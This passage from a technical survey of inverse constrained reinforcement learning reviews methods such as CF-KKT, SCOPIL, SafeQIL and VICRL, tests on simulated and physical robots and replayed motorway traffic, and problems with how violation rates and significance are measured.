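| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
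| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |

CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE on the second and third tasks, but on the others there was a trade-off between safety and reward. Results varied widely between seeds. Under a hard constraint, 54 or 74 violations in 1,000 steps is still a failure. On HalfCheetah, the learned constraint ranked states almost perfectly (a score of 0.993) and was stricter overall than the true one, so many of the violations on that task probably came from the policy rather than the constraint.

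Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network without the 200,000 suboptimal transitions, which included unsafe ones. To match the procedure used for ICSDICE, they then removed the transitions that the learned constraint marked as forbidden and used the rest in training the robots' final policy. The experiment therefore shows that CF-KKT can learn a constraint without recorded violations, but not that it can produce a good policy without them. The maze tests come closer to showing the latter, because the planner needed only the learned map.

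CF-KKT also needs a known, differentiable reward function. When the researchers replaced it with a network trained to match the reward's values, HalfCheetah made 133.5 violations per episode. Training the network to match the reward's gradient as well reduced this to 51.1, but that requires the true gradient, which a designer without a reward formula doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues also list three limitations: the method treats time steps separately, it depends on the quality of the learned dynamics away from the demonstrations, and its loss weights depend on the environment.

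### Learning a safe policy without a constraint

Some methods train a safe policy directly, without learning a constraint. They don't have to locate the boundary, but they leave no constraint to reuse when the task changes. Two such methods, SCOPIL and SafeQIL, run partly trained policies in the environment, so they need a simulator as much as the usual ICRL loop does.

SCOPIL, from Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, treats closeness to the expert as the constraint:

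$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi(a|s)\big] - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) \le \delta.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy and $\delta$ is the permitted mismatch. The first term of the constraint is large when the policy gives the expert's actions a low probability. One multiplier adjusts the weight on imitation, and a second, $\alpha$, keeps the policy's entropy near a target. The paper calls this method double dual gradient descent. Including entropy in the constraint is meant to reduce the oscillation that primal-dual methods are prone to.

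In a simulated game, the agent tilted a board to roll a ball into a hole without crossing a line or a circle. After training on 40 demonstrations, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for Anwar and colleagues' ICRL algorithm and 1.99 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward was slightly lower, at −13.5 compared with −11.9 for ICRL and −11.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The ICRL agent tended to cut through the circle, which Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute to its classifier blending the expert's two routes around the circle. SCOPIL's violations rose to 1.71 per game when the board had two lines and seven circles. The tests began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. Papadopoulos and Vouros leave the problem of obeying the constraints during training to future work.

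Papadopoulos and Vouros designed their later method, SafeQIL, to handle states outside the demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ that a state belongs with those the expert visited, and the robot learns from a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty:

$$p\,r + (1-p)\log p.$$

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with $p = 0.9$ scores 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with $p = 0.1$ scores −1.97. Unlike Anwar and colleagues' method, SafeQIL scores each step separately, so a robot that has strayed from familiar states still gains by returning to them. It also discourages the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state from exceeding a bound taken from a similar demonstrated state, so that the robot is less likely to pursue a large reward there.

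SafeQIL was compared with several methods on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using 40 human demonstrations per task and three random seeds. VICRL is an ICRL method that learns a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average cost, then the reward.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 34, 5.3 | 63, 21.9 | 49, 27.5 | 0, 11.4 |
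| PointCircle2 | 29, 27.1 | 5, 26.3 | 392, 58.8 | 0, 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 70, −3.8 | 35, −14.1 | 299, 19.5 | 0, 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 57, −0.6 | 56, −9.1 | 245, 1.5 | 0, 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30–92% compared with training without a constraint, and it avoided VICRL's very low rewards on the two car tasks. The evidence that its bound on values helps is weaker, because removing the bound on PointGoal1 lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, although results then varied much more between seeds. On all four tasks, SafeQIL's cost exceeded the budget of 25 that Tetteh and Fleming used for similar tasks. The people who recorded the demonstrations with a keyboard had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks.

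## Tests on robots and vehicles

In a simulator, violations are harmless, and the experimenter can hide a constraint and then check whether the algorithm finds it. This check usually isn't possible with recordings of people, because nobody knows exactly which rules they were following. On a physical robot, each violation can also do damage. As tests get closer to a working robot, they therefore provide less evidence, and the results are harder to score.

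### Simulated robots and replayed traffic

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a common set of tests because earlier researchers had each designed their own. Some had used robot arms, quadrotors or humanoid hands, but the equipment was not widely available and no type of robot appeared in every study. The benchmark has five simulated robots, a highway-driving task and some small grids.

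HalfCheetah and Ant keep the position limit of −3 from Anwar and colleagues' tests. A two-legged walker has the same limit, and a swimming robot must not go beyond 0.5. The fifth task is to balance a pole on a cart. The cart earns the full reward of 1 per step only to the left of −0.01, but positions left of −0.015 are forbidden, so the permitted strip with full reward is only 0.005 wide.

The highway task uses HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The researchers divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each episode, the policy controls one car in a randomly chosen scenario, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. One version of the task has a hidden speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other has a minimum distance of 20 m to other cars.

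The researchers generated the demonstrations by training expert policies on the chosen constraints with a primal-dual method and discarding every episode that contained a violation. The recorded drivers provide only the traffic, because their true constraints are unknown and the researchers could not have scored an algorithm that learned from their driving.

#### Learning a range of constraints

The benchmark compares four methods. The first is the adversarial baseline from earlier sections, which has no multiplier. The other three train the policy with a primal-dual method. They are a plain classifier that separates expert data from the policy's data, the maximum-entropy algorithm of Anwar and colleagues, and VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark.

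VICRL learns a Beta distribution over the permission $\phi$ for each state-action pair, where the other methods learn a single number. It chooses the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\,|\,\phi)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\phi\,|\,\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(\phi)\big].$$

The first term rewards constraints that make the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ likely, and the second keeps $q$ close to a prior $p(\phi)$. During training, the cost of an action is one minus a permission drawn from the distribution. Suppose two actions have an average permission of 0.9, but one follows Beta(9, 1) and the other follows the more uncertain Beta(0.9, 0.1). A draw falls below 0.5 about once in 500 for the first action and once in 13 for the second. The policy therefore receives high costs more often where the evidence is weak.

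In the table, each cell gives the share of episodes with any violation, then the average reward earned without one.

| Task | Adversarial baseline | Classifier | Maximum entropy | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%, 3,478 | 47%, 870 | 40%, 3,025 | 0%, 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%, 7,214 | 0%, 11,956 | 0%, 8,546 | 2%, 13,670 |
| Pole on a cart | 100%, 0.85 | 58%, 5.7 | 73%, 1.0 | 39%, 6.6 |
| Walker | 0%, 28 | 0%, 49 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
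| Swimmer | 42%, 578 | 84%, 142 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14%, −19 | 33%, −0.3 | 31%, 1.0 | 24%, −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | 19%, −17 | 33%, 3.8 | 41%, 2.2 | 31%, 4.6 |

VICRL had the best overall record, but no method was best everywhere. The adversarial baseline had the fewest violations on the highway, yet it earned far less reward than the others, partly because it drove off the road much more often. No method reliably prevented collisions. Even VICRL broke the hidden rule in about a quarter to a third of its drives, far too often for a real car.

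A version of the highway task with both hidden rules cut the reward substantially, while violation rates stayed about the same.

#### Noise in the demonstrations and the dynamics

Liu and colleagues simulated careless experts by adding random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained a violation. As that share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more and received less reward. Performance fell most for the adversarial baseline and the classifier. The maximum-entropy algorithm was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

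Noise in the robots' movements did less harm, and the methods got worse only at the largest of three noise levels. A moderate amount even reduced violations for the classifier and the maximum-entropy algorithm, because it made their constraints stricter. Gaurav and colleagues saw a similar effect with their soft-constraint method on a grid, where the error in the learned constraint was 0.08 without random moves, 0.02 when a tenth of moves were random, and 0.08 again when half were. They suggest that a little randomness makes the policy visit more states, which gives the algorithm more to compare with the demonstrations.

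#### A simulated race car

Racing leaves little room for imitation errors, because a small deviation in a fast corner can put the car into a wall. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, trained a policy that sees only a camera image and its own velocities. It imitates an expert controller that knows the car's exact state. The training loss adds a safety term to the usual imitation error:

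$$\|\pi(y) - \pi^E(s)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda \log p_{\text{safe}}(s').$$

Here $y$ is what the policy observes, $s'$ is the predicted next state, and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is a learned estimate of the probability that the car can still finish from there. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The weight $\lambda$ stays fixed during training, so this is not a primal-dual method.

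The labels for $p_{\text{safe}}$ depend on the outcome of each lap. Every state on a successful lap counts as safe. A state on a failed lap counts as unsafe unless known safe states surround it, since the early part of the lap may have been recoverable. The method therefore estimates both where the walls are and when a crash has become unavoidable.

With camera images, the policy completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while ordinary imitation never completed more than ten. Its average lap took 5.67 seconds, about 18% longer than the expert's 4.81. Performance varied a lot during training. The researchers recommend stopping at the peak, which makes the best result look more typical than it was. The method also learns from crashes, which would be expensive on a physical car. Cao and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and expect performance to degrade in the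 real world.

### Recordings of people walking and driving

Real people are a harder test than trained policies because they don't maximise a reward that the researcher has written down. Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment is unusual because it combines human demonstrators with a constraint that anyone can check, an obstacle on the floor. Their algorithm marked only part of the obstacle, along with three squares of empty floor. A lower stopping threshold might have completed the obstacle, but it could also have added more false squares. All 16 volunteers had the same start and goal, so the recordings provide little evidence about floor that nobody had a reason to cross. The experiment also didn't test the resulting map by having a robot or policy use it.

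Gaurav and colleagues learned a constraint directly from motorway drivers, using about 100 HighD recordings from one stretch of road. Their constraint network had two inputs, the car's speed and the distance from its centre to the centre of the car in front. The simulated car controlled only its acceleration and had to reach the far end of the road without a collision.

The learned cost was high when the distance was short for the speed. It became high below roughly 60–80 m at 20 m/s and below 125–150 m near 40 m/s, which implies a gap of about 3 to 4 seconds at both speeds. The adversarial baseline and Anwar and colleagues' algorithm gave a similar gap at the lower speed but a longer one, 4 to 4.5 seconds, at the higher speed. Both also assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in.

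The distance sensibly grows with speed, but a gap of 3 to 4 seconds is well above the two seconds that Liu and colleagues cite as the usual recommendation. The drivers may have chosen to keep a longer gap, or traffic may have been light enough that they rarely came closer. Recordings from one stretch of road aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Even the soft-constraint method, which overlapped least with the drivers' behaviour, assigned a high cost to some states they had entered.

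A second experiment used about 1,000 lane changes from ExiD, another set of motorway recordings. The state was the car's distance from the centre of the target lane, and the action was its sideways speed. The learned constraint required a car 10 m from the centre line to move towards it at 1 m/s or more, and allowed any sideways speed at 2.5 m. Neither baseline produced a reasonable constraint.

Of the experiments on human data, the lane-change experiment comes closest to the full combination of inverse reinforcement learning and primal-dual optimisation, because it used a primal-dual method for the inner problem. The following-distance experiment used a penalty method instead. However, the researchers had chosen lane changes with no other vehicles nearby, so the drivers had no traffic to avoid, and a rule to move towards the target lane mostly restates the task. The true constraint was unknown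 in both motorway experiments, so the researchers judged the results from maps of the learned cost.

### Physical robots

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up to *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by the same team, is the clearest attempt to move ICRL from simulation to hardware. It uses Duckietown, a teaching platform in which small wheeled robots drive around model roads. The known reward was speed, and the unknown constraint was to stay in the right-hand lane. The expert was a scripted controller that ran in the simulator and had access to the exact position of the robot and the lanes. It steered along an arc towards a point ahead on the centre of the lane.

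The team learned a penalty with their simplified method, which drops the primal-dual loop, and trained for 4 million simulated steps with each of three random seeds. They compared the result with three alternatives. A policy rewarded only for speed drove well but often left its lane. Policies trained on a hand-designed reward or on a reward learned entirely from demonstrations mostly stayed in the lane but made little progress. The learned penalty balanced progress and lane-keeping better. On a large loop, it nearly doubled the speed-only policy's time in lane, although the two slow policies still spent more of their time in the lane.

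The team then put the policy from the best seed on a physical robot, on a track built to resemble the simulated small loop. The robot made a few successful turns without any special preparation for the move from simulation. This is encouraging for a first attempt, but the page does not report the number of laps, lane departures or failed runs on hardware.

#### A robot arm with an unknown reward

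Manipulation raises the problem that the designer often can't specify the reward exactly. Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, infer the reward and the constraints from the same demonstrations. Their method relies on the fact that an obstacle affects a movement only where the movement touches its boundary:

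1. Divide each demonstration into overlapping segments of three points.
2. For each segment, use the KKT conditions to estimate how strongly the person penalised each part of the state and the control effort, as if no unknown constraint existed.
3. Flag segments whose estimates are outliers, because an obstacle probably distorted them.
4. Fit one set of weights to all the remaining segments.
5. With those weights fixed, solve the KKT conditions again for the forbidden boxes, using a mixed-integer programme.

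In eight simulated scenes with one to three obstacles, the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions was 99.4% of their combined area, the same as when the algorithm received the true weights. The weights on the state sum to one, and shifting two of them by only 0.01 reduced the overlap to 49% or 24%, depending on the direction. After a shift of 0.02, the solver converged in only one of the eight scenes.

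This sensitivity matters because most ICRL algorithms take the reward as given. But the simulated demonstrations were exactly optimal, so even a tiny error in the weights contradicted them. A method that tolerates imperfect demonstrations might also tolerate imperfect rewards.

Chaubey and colleagues collected demonstrations of a manipulation task with a real robot arm, learned a forbidden region in position and angle, and used the result to generate new trajectories. In one demonstration, the outlier test wrongly flagged a segment that the constraint had not affected. This kind of error removes good data from the reward estimate, while missing a segment affected by an obstacle would distort the estimate. The method solves equations for whole trajectories and trains no policy, so the experiment doesn't test primal-dual optimisation.

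#### Hand-written constraints on hardware

Primal-dual training has worked on a physical robot when people wrote the constraint by hand. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, directly on the hardware. They limited how far its body could pitch and roll, so that it would fall less often, and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier on this limit as the robot learned. Minitaur learned to walk on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with crevices. Tilt is easy to constrain because a robot can measure it at every step and an engineer can choose a sensible limit, but there is no comparable sensor for the risk of breaking a plate.

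The physical robots described in earlier sections also used other methods to enforce their boundaries. CORE put boundaries around the hazards it inferred from camera images, and Vishwakarma and colleagues' robot planned with a learned barrier function.

The table lists the tests from simulation to hardware.

| System | Who demonstrated | What the algorithm learned | Primal-dual method? | Outcome |
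|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated robots, Liu and colleagues | trained policies | a cost function | yes, except the adversarial baseline | 0–59% of episodes with a violation for VICRL |
| Car in replayed traffic, Liu and colleagues | trained policies | a cost function | yes, except the adversarial baseline | 24–31% of episodes with a violation for VICRL |
| Simulated race car, Cao and colleagues | a controller with full information | which states are safe | no | 50 laps in a row from camera images |
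| Walking paths, Scobee and Sastry | 16 volunteers | forbidden floor squares | no | part of the obstacle, three false squares |
| Following distance, Gaurav and colleagues | motorway drivers | a cost on speed and distance | no | a gap of 3–4 seconds, true rule unknown |
| Lane changes, Gaurav and colleagues | motorway drivers | a cost on position and sideways speed | yes | a plausible map, true rule unknown |
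| Robot arm, Chaubey and colleagues | a person | reward weights and a forbidden region | no | new trajectories, one error in outlier detection |
| Duckietown robot, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* | a scripted controller | a penalty for leaving the lane | no | a few successful turns |

### What the scores measure

Violation rates from different papers are hard to compare. The benchmark reports the share of episodes with any violation, which rises with episode length. If violations began at random, once in every 3,600 steps on average, 24% of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one. Zhang and colleagues count violating steps instead. Their figure of 54 per 1,000 on HalfCheetah could mean a brief violation in every episode or a few episodes spent almost entirely in the forbidden region. Neither measure accounts for the size of a violation, so a car that is 1 cm too close counts the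 same as one that is 15 m too close.

The benchmark also confirms what the earlier transfer tests suggested, that a good policy can come from a wrong constraint. On its grids, most methods reproduced the expert's behaviour well, but the constraints they learned differed clearly from the true ones and usually forbade too much. Gaurav and colleagues found that a more accurate constraint can also come with a worse policy. In their HalfCheetah test, their method's constraint error was 0.05, compared with 0.35 for Anwar and colleagues' algorithm, but its policy matched the expert less closely on average. They attribute this to the policy optimiser, which failed to find the best behaviour under a nearly correct constraint. A useful test therefore has to report the constraint and the policy separately.

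#### Rules that are easy to write down

Each hidden constraint in the benchmark's robot and highway tasks is a limit on one quantity. An engineer who could state such a limit wouldn't need to learn it. These tests are a reasonable first check, because an algorithm that can't find a wall at −3 won't find a subtler rule, but success is weak evidence that an algorithm can learn rules that depend on context. The ICRL survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of merging on a motorway, where the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. The benchmark's minimum distance is 20 m in all conditions.

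Some experiments make the search easier still by limiting the variables the algorithm considers. The network that learned the following distance from drivers' behaviour received only speed and distance, so it couldn't have learned a constraint on anything else.

The benchmark's thresholds also depend on what its experts could do. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster at the start of a scenario. They tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 m, but the expert policy often drove off the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 m. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, a car covers that distance in two-thirds of a second, so a policy can obey the rule and still follow much too closely.

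#### Experts that resemble the learner

In the benchmark, the expert and most of the learners use the same reward and the same primal-dual algorithm, so the demonstrations fit the learners' assumptions unusually well. A person carrying a cup may slow down out of habit, tiredness or politeness, and an algorithm given only the official reward could wrongly infer a safety rule from any of these. Removing every episode with a violation makes the data even cleaner, but a robot's owner could do this only if they already knew the constraint.

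Trained experts are not always optimal either. On some of the easier tasks, ICRL policies earned more reward than the expert they learned from. If an expert misses a better route that is permitted, the algorithm may learn to forbid that route.

#### Few seeds and fewer trials

The benchmark used five random seeds for the simulated robots and three for the highway. Its significance tests compare 100 runs of the trained policies within each seed and average the p-values over the seeds. Many runs of one policy give a precise estimate of its performance, but they don't show whether retraining would produce a similar policy. The averaging also causes an inconsistency, because the results mark the classifier's 47% violation rate on HalfCheetah as significantly worse than VICRL's 0%, but the average p-value in the appendix is 0.079, above the stated threshold of 0.05.

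The margins printed beside the violation rates have a similar limitation, because they probably describe variation between episodes and not between trained policies. For all five robots, the margins are within 0.03 of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. On the swimmer, for example, VICRL's rate is 0.59 with a margin of 0.23, and $0.59 \times 0.41 = 0.24$. One seed on a simulated robot took two to four hours, so twenty seeds for one method on one robot would take 40 to 80 hours of computing.

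Hardware tests need many more trials than these experiments include. To show with 95% confidence that a robot violates its constraint in fewer than 1% of runs, a researcher needs 299 runs in a row without a violation. If each run takes five minutes, that is about 25 hours of driving, and a single violation would require more runs.
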